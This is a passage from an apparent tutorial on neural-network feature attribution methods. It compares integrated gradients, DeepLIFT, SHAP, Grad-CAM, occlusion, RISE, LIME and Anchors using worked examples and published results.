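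For the small network at (2, 1) with baseline (0, 0), the line runs through the points (2α, α). x1 is larger than x2 along the whole line, so the gradient is always (0, 2) and the scores are (2·0, 1·2) = (0, 2). Gradient times input gives the same scores because the network has no constants. Shrinking the input towards zero therefore never switches a ReLU on or off, so the gradient at the input equals the average along the line. The two methods disagree on the saturating network because it has a constant inside its ReLU.

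Because the scores add up to a known total, users can sum them over groups of features. In a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target, Sundararajan and colleagues found that pairs of bonded atoms accounted for 46% of one prediction and all other pairs for −3%. The method also exposed a flaw in a related network. Several atoms in a molecule received identical scores despite having different neighbours, because the architecture did not fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs.

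### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) gets by with a single backward pass. It first runs the baseline, which Shrikumar and colleagues call the reference, through the network and records the value of every unit. It then passes a signal back from the output as backpropagation does, but replaces the slope of each nonlinear unit with a multiplier. Under the method's rescale rule, a unit with function f has the multiplier

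m = (f(z) − f(z')) / (z − z')

where z is the sum entering the unit for the actual input and z' is the sum for the reference. At the input layer, the signal is multiplied by x_i − x'_i to give the score. When z and z' nearly coincide, the software uses the ordinary slope to avoid dividing by a tiny number.

In the saturation example, the sum entering the ReLU goes from 1 at the reference to −1 at the input, and the ReLU's output goes from 1 to 0. The ReLU's multiplier is therefore (0 − 1)/(−1 − 1) = 0.5. The two weights of −1 between x and the output cancel, so the multiplier for x is also 0.5. Since x changed by 2, its score is 0.5 × 2 = 1.

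Ancona and colleagues showed that DeepLIFT reduces to gradient times input if all the nonlinear units are ReLUs, the network has no constants and the baseline is zero. Every unit then has a reference value of 0, and the multiplier becomes LRP's ratio f(z)/z, which for a ReLU equals the slope. The small network meets these conditions, so DeepLIFT gives (0, 2). The saturating network has a constant, and its scores are 1 and 0. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an early account of DeepLIFT, notes that constants are usually present in practice.

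Constants can also make gradient times input scores jump. For a unit ReLU(x − 10), the score of x is 0 just below x = 10 and slightly more than 10 just above it, with −10 assigned to the constant, although the output has barely changed. DeepLIFT gives x a score equal to the output's rise above zero.

A DeepLIFT multiplier is the average slope of a unit between its reference value and its actual value. In a network with one hidden layer, the sums entering the ReLUs change at a constant rate along the straight line from baseline to input, so DeepLIFT and integrated gradients agree exactly. With more layers they can differ. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT approximated integrated gradients well in most of their tests but failed on recurrent networks that multiply signals together, where its scores no longer add up to the change in output.

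The rescale rule can also give misleading scores when one feature cancels another. Suppose a network computes the smaller of two inputs, both of which are zero in the reference. The rule gives all the credit to the smaller input, although the output would be zero if the larger input were zero. Shrikumar and colleagues' RevealCancel rule instead separates the positive and negative contributions to each unit. It measures the effect of each group before and after the other is added, and averages the two results. Each input then gets half the credit. In the small network at (2, 1), RevealCancel changes the scores from (0, 2) to (−0.5, 2.5).

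The DeepLIFT paper tested the rules on simulated DNA sequences of 200 letters containing short patterns that two proteins recognise. One of the network's tasks was to detect whether both patterns were present. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and the rescale rule sometimes gave no credit to one of the patterns even though the answer depended on both. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer fixed this. Using it in every layer made the scores noisier, probably because it also credited weak signals that the earlier layers had filtered out.

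### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Applied to a network, the method starts from the baseline and switches the features to their actual values one after another, recording how much each changes the output. The size of the change depends on the order, so the method averages over all orders. For the small network at (2, 1) with baseline (0, 0) there are two:

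| Order | Outputs along the way | Change from x1 | Change from x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, then x2 | 0, 0, 2 | 0 | 2 |
| x2, then x1 | 0, 3, 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Average | | −0.5 | 2.5 |

The Shapley values are (−0.5, 2.5), which add up to 2, as do the scores (0, 2) from integrated gradients. Integrated gradients follows the straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 1), which never enters the region where x1 lowers the output, but one of the two Shapley orders changes x2 first and passes through that region at (0, 1).

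The general formula groups together all orders in which the same set of features S comes before feature i:

φ_i = Σ over S of [|S|! · (N − |S| − 1)! / N!] · [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here N is the number of features and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The number of sets doubles with every added feature, so exact computation is infeasible for images. Sundararajan and colleagues also warn that mixtures of input and baseline may not resemble anything in the training data and may produce artefacts. The points on the straight line from baseline to input, which integrated gradients uses, can also be unlike the training data.

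They also compare the two methods on a function that returns the smaller of its two inputs, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives (1, 0), because x1 is the smaller input along the whole line from the baseline to the input, and Shapley values give (0.5, 0.5). They call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned Shapley values into a practical toolkit called SHAP. They prove that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of effects of present features, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the scores add up to the output, missing features get zero, and a feature's score does not fall if the network changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every set of other features. The last property, which they call consistency, requires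 the scores to depend only on outputs where each feature is either fully present or fully absent. Integrated gradients lacks it because its scores also depend on the output at intermediate points.

SHAP replaces the single baseline with an average over data. v(S) becomes the expected output given the values of the features in S, and the scores add up to the difference between the output and its average. Since most networks can't run with features missing, SHAP must approximate this expectation. It can do so by assuming that the features are independent. If it also assumes that the model is linear, it can replace missing features with their averages.

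Several methods then estimate the scores. For a linear model with independent features, Linear SHAP simply multiplies the weight by the feature's distance from its average. Kernel SHAP works for any model. It switches random sets of features on and off and fits a linear model to the outputs, much like LIME, a method that explains a prediction with a simple stand-in model. Kernel SHAP gives a set with s of N features present the weight

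(N − 1) / [C(N, s) · s · (N − s)]

where C(N, s) is the number of sets of that size. With this weighting, the coefficients of the linear model are the Shapley values. The weight is infinite when all features are present or all are absent, which forces the linear model to match the network exactly in those two cases. In the small network with baseline (0, 0), the fit must satisfy φ1 + φ2 = 2 and come as close as possible to φ1 = 0 and φ2 = 3, the outputs with one feature present. The best compromise is (−0.5, 2.5).

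Deep SHAP is faster for neural networks. It calculates Shapley values for small components and combines them by passing DeepLIFT's multipliers backwards through the network, using the average input as the reference.

Assuming that features are independent can change their Shapley values. Suppose a model's output is x1, and x2 always equals x1 in the data, with 0 and 1 equally likely. At (1, 1) the output is 0.5 above its average. If the software fills in missing features independently, x1 gets all of the 0.5 and x2 gets nothing. With the true conditional expectation, knowing x2 reveals x1, so each feature gets 0.25. These conditional values reflect the information in each feature, but they give credit to x2, which the model doesn't use. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree in general only when the features are independent, so anyone reporting SHAP scores should state which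 version they used.

### Axioms

With three defensible methods and no independent record of the right scores, researchers have tried to choose between them by stating requirements, or axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues took this route after failing to find an experiment that could tell a bad attribution method from a badly behaved network. Nielsen and colleagues list further requirements in their tutorial. Three matter most for the methods in this section:

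- **Completeness**: the scores add up to the output for the input minus the output for the baseline.
- **Sensitivity**: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero score.
- **Implementation invariance**: equivalent networks get the same scores, which guided backpropagation failed to ensure.

| Method | Completeness | Sensitivity | Implementation invariance |
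|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | No | No | Yes |
| Gradient times input | No | No | Yes |
| DeepLIFT, rescale rule | Yes | Yes | No |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley values, fixed baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The entries for DeepLIFT apply to networks that don't multiply signals together. The gradient and gradient times input fail sensitivity in the saturation example.

To show that DeepLIFT breaks implementation invariance, Sundararajan and colleagues built two networks:

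f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))
g = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

The networks f and g differ only in where they subtract the 1. They compute the same function, because they do the same arithmetic when x1 is at least 1 and both output 0 when it is smaller. At (3, 1) with baseline (0, 0), both outputs are 1 and integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for each network. DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for f and (2, −1) for g. In f, the last ReLU's input rises from −1 to 1 while its output rises from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 0.5. In g, the 1 is subtracted before an earlier ReLU, so the last ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 1 and its multiplier is 1. Two training runs could produce different versions of the same function, and their DeepLIFT maps would then differ for no reason that a user could observe.

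Integrated gradients and Shapley values have all three properties but give different scores for the small network, so the axioms don't settle which method to use. Sundararajan and colleagues argue for the straight line because it is the simplest path and because it gives equal scores to features that play the same role and have the same values. They acknowledge that averaging over several paths, as Shapley values do, can also give such features equal scores. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers later found counterexamples to the original claims of uniqueness. It proves four new results that single out integrated gradients, each using a different set of axioms. Each result is a reason to use integrated gradients only for someone who wants those axioms to hold.

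### What the choice of baseline means

Every score in this section helps explain why the network's output at the input differs from its output at the baseline. The small network outputs 2 at (2, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0), and integrated gradients gives x1 a score of 0 and x2 a score of 2. With the baseline (0, 1), where the output is 3, the score of x1 becomes −1 and the score of x2 becomes 0, because only x1 differs between the input and the baseline. With the baseline (1, 1), where the output is also 2, both scores are 0 and the map is completely dark.

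Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing a baseline by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" They used a blank background for handwritten digits, and either the average frequency of each letter or scrambled copies of the same sequence for DNA. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no signal. A low score is not enough, because a tiny, carefully designed pattern could bring the "elephant" score of a microscope picture to zero. If that picture were the baseline, traces of the pattern would appear in the map. They prefer a black image for photographs and a vector of zeros for each word in text.

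*Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) points out that dark objects get almost no credit when the baseline is black. Gradient times input has the same problem. Replacing the black image with random noise doesn't make the baseline more meaningful, since the network wasn't trained on noise either.

Developers can also train a network to treat the baseline as neutral. *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (2018) used a molecule with all features set to zero as the baseline. Each training batch of 99 examples contained 33 real molecules, 33 copies of the blank molecule labelled active and 33 labelled inactive. The network learned to predict 0.5 for the blank molecule, so the scores showed how a real molecule's features moved its prediction above or below 0.5. This method requires control over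 the network's training.

### The constant-shift test

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested whether saliency maps change when the same data are represented differently. They trained a network on MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and made a second network for the shifted images, adjusting the first layer's biases to compensate. The two networks had the same weights, predictions and gradients. They argue that a reliable method should produce the same map for both, a requirement they call input invariance.

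Plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed, but gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation failed. Integrated gradients failed with a baseline of zeros but passed with a black image, set to the lowest pixel value in the data. SmoothGrad had the same result as the method it averaged.

The same happens in the small network. Subtracting 1 from both features turns (2, 1) into (1, 0), and changing h1 to ReLU(x1 + x2 + 2) compensates for the shift. The gradient is still (0, 2). But the baseline (0, 0) now corresponds to the old input (1, 1), where the output is already 2, so integrated gradients gives (0, 0) instead of (0, 2). Moving the baseline to (−1, −1) restores the original scores. In the digits experiment, the shift likewise changed the meaning of zero from black to white.

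*Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022) objects that the test was unfair because the black baseline moved with the data and the baseline of zeros did not. Shifting the zero baseline by the same amount left the map unchanged. The paper describes the explanation after a cross-shaped shift, which changed only some of the pixels, as "irreducible", apparently meaning that the original map did not come back. The formula implies that it should have, because if the input and the baseline move together and the network compensates, neither the distance between them nor the gradients along the line change. Any remaining difference would have to come from something else in the experiment.

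Kindermans and colleagues also designed input shifts that change the maps from integrated gradients even with a black baseline. When they added a pattern of checkered boxes to every image, the boxes appeared in the maps. In another experiment, they computed a shift that would make gradient times input produce a drawing of a cat as the map for a particular digit, limiting the shift to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible. The cat appeared in the maps for gradient times input, layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients with either baseline. PatternAttribution, which estimates its reference from variation in the data, was unaffected.

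The reply answers the charge that integrated gradients is inconsistent if the user knows about the shift and moves the baseline to match. But someone given a trained network and a saliency map may not know how the developers encoded the data. A cat in the saliency map for a digit would look suspicious, but a similar distortion in an audio or language model could go unnoticed.

### What complete and linear methods cannot tell

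Even a well-chosen baseline doesn't settle what users can infer from a score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024) that a large class of methods can be no better than guessing at some common tasks. One is recourse, such as telling a rejected loan applicant whether raising or lowering a feature would help. Another is checking whether the output responds at all to a suspect feature, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

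The theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP qualify. The theorem also makes two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
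- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain models that behave in any of the ways under consideration inside the neighbourhood and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

A user looks at the scores and decides between two hypotheses about the feature, for example that raising it increases the output or that raising it decreases the output. Bilodeau and colleagues define specificity as the chance of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity as the chance of accepting the second when that one is true. Both refer to the worst case among the models that fit. The theorem states that

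specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A person who tosses a coin without looking at the scores gets 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

The argument relies on the gap between the input and the baseline. Suppose the model uses only one feature. Completeness then fixes that feature's score as the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, whatever happens near the input. Three models with x = 2 and a baseline of 0 show the problem:

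| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Complete score | Slope at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x − ReLU(2x − 3) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

All three models get a score of 1, but near x = 2 the first is flat, the second rises and the third falls. The proof generalises this by constructing a model with any given behaviour near the input and any given score, changing the output only around the baseline. Two models can therefore behave identically near the input and get different scores.

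A positive score therefore doesn't guarantee that raising the feature will raise the output, and a score of zero doesn't guarantee that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the estimated benefit of treatment, a conclusion that the scores alone can't support.

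The theorem shows that methods can satisfy completeness and linearity and still be uninformative about local behaviour. It does not show that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is how Sarpong and Commey summarise it. The methods still correctly account for the whole difference from the baseline, which is what completeness concerns, and for linear models their scores do show how the output responds. The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can reliably show whether an output responds to sufficiently small changes. It becomes unreliable for larger ones, as in the saturation example.

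The theorem covers the worst case, and the scores might be more reliable for networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a complete and linear score has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time for one-feature models of the form a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn at random. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and measured how the output changed when a feature moved by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on the images. The image tests used individual pixels, while people usually read a heat map by regions, so the image results are weaker evidence about that use.

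Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then asking the network directly. To check whether the output responds to a feature, one can run the network with many different values of that feature and see if the output moves. If the output can change at a rate of at most L, the chance of detecting a change of size ε within a range δ after n runs is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(L·δ))ⁿ

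and the test never raises a false alarm. With L = 1, a range of 0.05 and a change of 0.01, five runs detect the change about 92% of the time. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten pixels of a watermark, a similar guarantee takes roughly 20,000 runs.

A few runs of the small network are enough to show how its output depends on x1. With x2 held at 1, the output falls from 3 to 2.5 to 2 as x1 rises from 0 to 0.5 to 1. Raising x1 further has no effect, and the output is still 2 when x1 is 1.5 or 2.5. Each of this section's scores for x1 (0, −0.5 and −1) reduces that curve to one number.

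## Maps from image regions, masking and local stand-in models

Running the small network with several values of x1 required no gradients and no access to its hidden units. Occlusion, RISE, LIME and Anchors explain large networks the same way, by changing the input and recording how the output changes. On photographs they usually change whole regions, because changing one pixel out of about 50,000 rarely affects the output. Grad-CAM also scores regions, but it uses the network's internal activations and needs only part of a backward pass.

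### Grad-CAM

Image networks usually start with convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid that records how strongly the filter responded at each position. Filters in late layers respond to complex patterns such as parts of objects. The fully connected layers that often follow mix all the positions together. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, therefore build their map from the last convolutional layer, where they expect the best compromise between meaning and position. The procedure has five steps:

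1. Run the network and save the feature maps A_k of that layer.
2. Pass the gradient of the class score S back to that layer and stop there.
3. Average the gradient over the Z cells of each feature map: α_k = (1/Z) · Σ over cells of ∂S/∂A_k(cell).
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight α_k, add up the results and apply a ReLU: L = ReLU(Σ over k of α_k·A_k).
5. Enlarge L to the size of the picture by interpolating between cells.

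The ReLU removes cells with a negative total, which probably belong to other classes. Without it, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the target object. Grad-CAM can explain a network as it is. An older method, class activation mapping (CAM), used similar weighted sums but worked only for networks with one particular design, so developers often had to alter and retrain a network first.

The Grad-CAM map is coarse because it has only one value for each cell of the last feature maps. In VGG-16 these have 14 × 14 cells, so each cell stands for a square of 16 × 16 pixels in a picture 224 pixels wide. Enlarging the map smooths it without adding detail. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the "tiger cat" map covers only the cat and the "boxer" map only the dog, whereas guided backpropagation gives nearly the same map for both classes. But the Grad-CAM map is too coarse to show whether the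 cat's stripes mattered. Selvaraju and colleagues recover the stripes by multiplying the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map, a combination they call Guided Grad-CAM. The fine detail comes entirely from guided backpropagation, so it has all the weaknesses of that method.

Averaging the gradient also discards information about position. If a pattern raises the class score on the left of the image and lowers it equally on the right, its feature map gets a weight of zero and disappears from the result.

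Selvaraju and colleagues drew boxes around the highlighted areas and compared them with the true positions of objects in ImageNet photographs. On VGG-16, Grad-CAM had a top-1 localisation error of 56.5%, compared with 61.1% for the gradient maps of Simonyan and colleagues. As with the 2013 localisation test, a low error doesn't show that the network used the object to make its decision.

### Grad-CAM++

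When a photograph contains several dogs, Grad-CAM may highlight only one of them. *Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) explains this using a made-up network with three 80-cell feature maps. Parts of the object activate 15 cells in the first map, 4 in the second and 2 in the third. The gradient is 1 at each active cell and 0 elsewhere, so the average gradients are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80. The largest part therefore appears 7.5 times as bright as the smallest, although a small change in any active cell would affect the score equally.

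Grad-CAM++ replaces the average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients:

w_k = Σ over cells of α_k(cell) · ReLU(∂Y/∂A_k(cell))

In the made-up network, setting each α to 1 divided by the sum of the map's gradients gives all three maps a weight of 1. The coefficients that the method really uses come from second and third derivatives, with Y = exp(S) as the quantity to explain. For a ReLU network they simplify to

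α_k(cell) = 1 / (2 + g·T)

where g is the gradient of S at the cell and T is the total activation of the feature map. With g = 1, the three maps get weights in the proportion 0.88 to 0.67 to 0.5. The largest part is still the brightest, but only by a factor of about 1.8.

Grad-CAM++ needs a single backward pass and has the same coarse grid as Grad-CAM. Chattopadhyay and colleagues consider their maps' greater coverage of each object an advantage. But if a network recognises snakes by the head alone, a map that covers the whole snake is less faithful than one that covers only the head.

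### Hiding one region at a time

Zeiler and Fergus tested whether their network recognised objects or only their surroundings. They slid a grey square across a picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position, a technique called occlusion. For a photograph of a Pomeranian, the probability fell sharply when the square hid the dog's face. If the face was hidden but a ball was still visible, the network predicted "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest feature map in the top convolutional layer responded to lettering on the car, but hiding the wheel affected the prediction most. A strong response inside the network therefore does not prove that the decision depended on the feature that caused it.

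A region's occlusion score is the output for the full picture minus the output with that region hidden by a grey square. The network runs once on the full picture and once for each position of the square. A square 64 pixels wide that moves 8 pixels at a time has 441 positions in a 224 by 224 pixel picture. Repeating the procedure gives the same map, but changing the square's size or shade of grey may change the map.

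With zero as the replacement, occlusion gives the scores (−1, 2) for the small network at (2, 1), as worked out in the first section. These scores add up to 1, although the output is 2. Occlusion measures the effect of x1 only while x2 is present.

### Random masks: RISE

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide several regions at once. They multiply the picture by thousands of random masks, run the network on each result and give every pixel the average output over the masks that kept it:

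score(pixel) ≈ [1/(p·N)] · Σ over i of f(picture × mask_i) · mask_i(pixel)

Here f is the class probability, N is the number of masks and p is the probability that a mask keeps the pixel.

Each mask starts as a 7 × 7 grid whose cells are on or off with equal probability. The software enlarges the grid with soft edges and shifts it by a random amount. Petsiuk and colleagues avoid masking pixels independently because small scattered changes can cause large swings in the output and there would be too many possible masks to sample well. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which puts many such methods into a common framework, points out that the score is only approximately an average over kept pixels, because the enlargement leaves some pixels partly dimmed.

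In one example, ResNet50, an image network, labelled a photograph of sheep partly as "cow". The RISE map showed that the network recognised the white sheep but mistook a black one for a cow.

The small network has four possible masks at (2, 1). Its output is 2 with both features kept, 0 with only x1, 3 with only x2 and 0 with neither. RISE gives x1 the average of 2 and 0, which is 1, and gives x2 the average of 2 and 3, which is 2.5. The score of x1 is positive even though keeping x1 never raises the output. RISE scores are meaningful only relative to the average over all four masks, which is 1.25. Subtracting this average gives (−0.25, 1.25), where the score of x1 is correctly negative.

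Random masks make the map vary from run to run. For the small network, x1's score has a typical error of about 0.17 with 100 masks and 0.03 with 4,000. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, and still got some noisy maps, especially when objects in a picture differed in size.

### A linear stand-in: LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) also switches regions on and off, but then fits a simple model to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first divide the picture into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. They turn random sets of superpixels grey, run the network on each altered picture and look for the linear model g that minimises

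Σ over samples z of π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

The weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the altered picture and the original, makes altered pictures close to the original count most. To keep the explanation short, LIME selects a fixed number of superpixels with lasso regression, then fits their weights. For text, it removes words instead of superpixels.

With two features, LIME can try every combination. For the small network at (2, 1), a linear fit that weights all four combinations equally is

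g = 0.25 − 0.5·z1 + 2.5·z2

where z1 and z2 are 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. The scores are (−0.5, 2.5), the same as the Shapley values. This happens only because there are two features. Each score is then the average of the feature's effects with the other feature present and absent, and those are also the two orders that the Shapley calculation averages over. With more features, the two methods weight the combinations differently. The constant 0.25 matters as well, since a fit without it gives (−0.33, 2.67).

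LIME normally gives the combinations unequal weights. If each missing feature halves the weight, the scores become (−0.67, 2.33). As the weight of incomplete combinations shrinks towards zero, the scores approach the occlusion result, (−1, 2). The user controls these weights, and so the scores, by changing σ.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to inspect a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier was 94% accurate on held-out messages, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

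The choice of parts limits what LIME can find. If a network labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone, no set of superpixels will reveal that. Ribeiro and colleagues call the method fairly robust to sampling noise because of the distance weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) contradicts this, showing that LIME explanations contain uncertainty that users shouldn't overlook. Distance weights don't remove sampling noise and can make it worse, because samples with tiny weights contribute almost nothing and the fit depends on the few that are left.

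### If-then rules: Anchors

A linear stand-in doesn't show how far from the input it still applies. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) replaces LIME's linear model with an if-then rule that is "sufficient" for the prediction, meaning that while the rule holds, changes to the other features almost never alter the predicted class. A rule's precision is how often altered inputs that satisfy it keep the original prediction, and its coverage is the share of inputs to which it applies.

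Suppose the small network chooses class A when its output is above 1, and the software replaces each feature not in the rule with zero half the time. The rule "if x2 = 1, then A" has a precision of 100%, because the output is 2 or 3 whether or not x1 is replaced. The rule "if x1 = 2, then A" has a precision of 50%. The anchor is therefore "x2 = 1", which gives no score for x1 and doesn't show that x1 lowers the output.

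*MAnchors* (2025) describes a search that starts from an empty rule and tries adding each available condition. The search estimates each candidate's precision on random samples and stops if one is precise enough. Otherwise it keeps the most precise candidate and adds another condition. According to *A Sea of Words* (2022), a mathematical analysis of Anchors for text, the usual threshold is 0.95. The default software looks for the shortest rule above it, because computing coverage takes a lot of computation and short rules tend to cover more.

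The search needs more network runs when the candidate rules are harder to tell apart. Because precision is estimated from samples, a rule near the threshold can pass in one search and fail in the next. With 100 samples, the estimate for a rule with a true precision of 95% is typically off by about two percentage points.

| Method | Network runs for one explanation | Source of run-to-run variation |
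|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ | One forward pass and part of a backward pass | None |
| Occlusion | One per position, plus one (442 in the example above) | None |
| RISE | 4,000 for VGG-16, 8,000 for ResNet50 | Random masks |
| LIME | Often 1,000 to 5,000 | Random samples |
| Anchors | No fixed number | Random samples used to estimate precision |

The difference in cost is considerable. In 2016, LIME took about ten minutes to explain one prediction of the Inception image network.

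### Different neighbourhoods, different scores

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) prove in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight methods all approximate the network near the input with a linear model, whose weights are the scores. The methods differ in which altered inputs they use as the neighbourhood and which loss they use to measure the fit. Han and colleagues argue that these differences cause much of the disagreement between methods.

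LIME's loss compares the network's output with the linear model's. For gradient methods, Han and colleagues use a loss that compares the two models' gradients instead. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so its best fit is the average of the network's gradients over the neighbourhood. That average is SmoothGrad if the neighbourhood consists of noisy copies of the input, and it becomes the plain gradient as the noise shrinks to nothing. Integrated gradients comes from scaling the whole input by random fractions between 0 and 1.

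| Method | Altered inputs | What the linear model has to match | Scores at (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Noisy copies, noise shrinking to zero | Gradient | (0, 2) |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.5 | Noisy copies | Gradient | (−0.08, 2.08) |
| Gradient times input | Input scaled by a fraction close to 1 | Gradient | (0, 2) |
| Integrated gradients | Input scaled by fractions from 0 to 1 | Gradient | (0, 2) |
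| Occlusion | One feature at a time set to zero | Change in output | (−1, 2) |
| LIME, weight halved per missing feature | Random features set to zero | Output | (−0.67, 2.33) |
| Kernel SHAP | Random features set to zero, Shapley weights | Output | (−0.5, 2.5) |

The eighth method is C-LIME, a version of LIME that adds noise instead of removing features and on average gives the same scores as SmoothGrad. Guided backpropagation, the DeconvNet, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation don't fit the scheme, because their scores can differ between two networks that compute the same function. Han and colleagues also exclude Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. They cite Srinivas and Fleuret's finding that the gradient of a class score can change while every prediction stays the same.

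They then prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any linear model could achieve over all possible inputs. However well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, there is another in which its error reaches at least d. The proof takes the input where the explanation's error is largest and constructs a neighbourhood that extends to it. For the small network, the gradient explanation 2·x2 is exact around (2, 1), but at (0, 1) it predicts 2 and the true output is 3. If the network is linear, d is zero and one explanation can be right everywhere. The theorem rules out a best method for every purpose, but it allows the second neighbourhood to lie very far from the input, so it doesn't show that an explanation fails anywhere a user would care about.

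To choose between methods, Han and colleagues propose that a method should return the model's weights when the model is linear. For continuous data, gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass this test, while the other five methods return weight times value. They therefore recommend the first three for continuous data, and LIME, Kernel SHAP or occlusion for features that are either on or off. But the test favours those three for continuous data because it assumes that an explanation should measure sensitivity. Weight times value is the right answer to a question about contributions, as in the investment example from the first section.

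Experiments by Han and colleagues also show that the design of an evaluation can favour a particular method. They trained a network to predict life expectancy from 20 features of countries, then altered the features that each method had ranked lowest. If a ranking is good, this should barely change the prediction. When they set the features to zero, the methods that return weight times value did best. When they added random noise instead, gradients and SmoothGrad did best. They conclude that researchers need to choose the alterations in a test as carefully as the method they are testing.

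### The disagreement problem in practice

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who regularly used such methods. Twenty-two said they almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Twenty-four considered the methods' scores not directly comparable, so hardly anyone minded when the scores differed. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

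The researchers turned these concerns into six measures:

- **Feature agreement**: the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common.
- **Rank agreement**: the share that also have the same rank.
- **Sign agreement**: the share that also have the same sign.
- **Signed rank agreement**: the share that match in both rank and sign.
- **Rank correlation**: how similarly the explanations order a chosen set of features.
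- **Pairwise rank agreement**: the share of feature pairs that both put in the same order.

For the small network, RISE gives (1, 2.5) and the equally weighted linear fit gives (−0.5, 2.5). With k = 2, their feature agreement and rank agreement are both 1, but their sign agreement is 0.5.

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP, gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad on tables, news articles and photographs. They increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much, so random variation accounts for little of the disagreement. They trained one neural network on a seven-feature table from COMPAS, a system for assessing defendants' risk of reoffending. For that network, ten of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on several defendants. Feature agreement looked better, but the researchers compared each method's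 top five features, and any two sets of five chosen from seven share at least three.

Gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other, as the account of Han and colleagues predicts. The same split appeared with logistic regression, whose class score is linear, so the complexity of neural networks can't be its only cause. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may grow with model complexity because the methods have more difficulty finding the true explanation. But if the methods measure different things, as Koenen and Wright argue, there may be no single true explanation to find.

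The methods disagreed more on the news articles, where rank agreement for the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs. For photographs, the rank correlation between LIME and Kernel SHAP was 0.90 when they scored the same superpixels, while the correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001 over individual pixels. These two figures aren't comparable, because a correlation over all pixels also counts the order of thousands of pixels with scores near zero.

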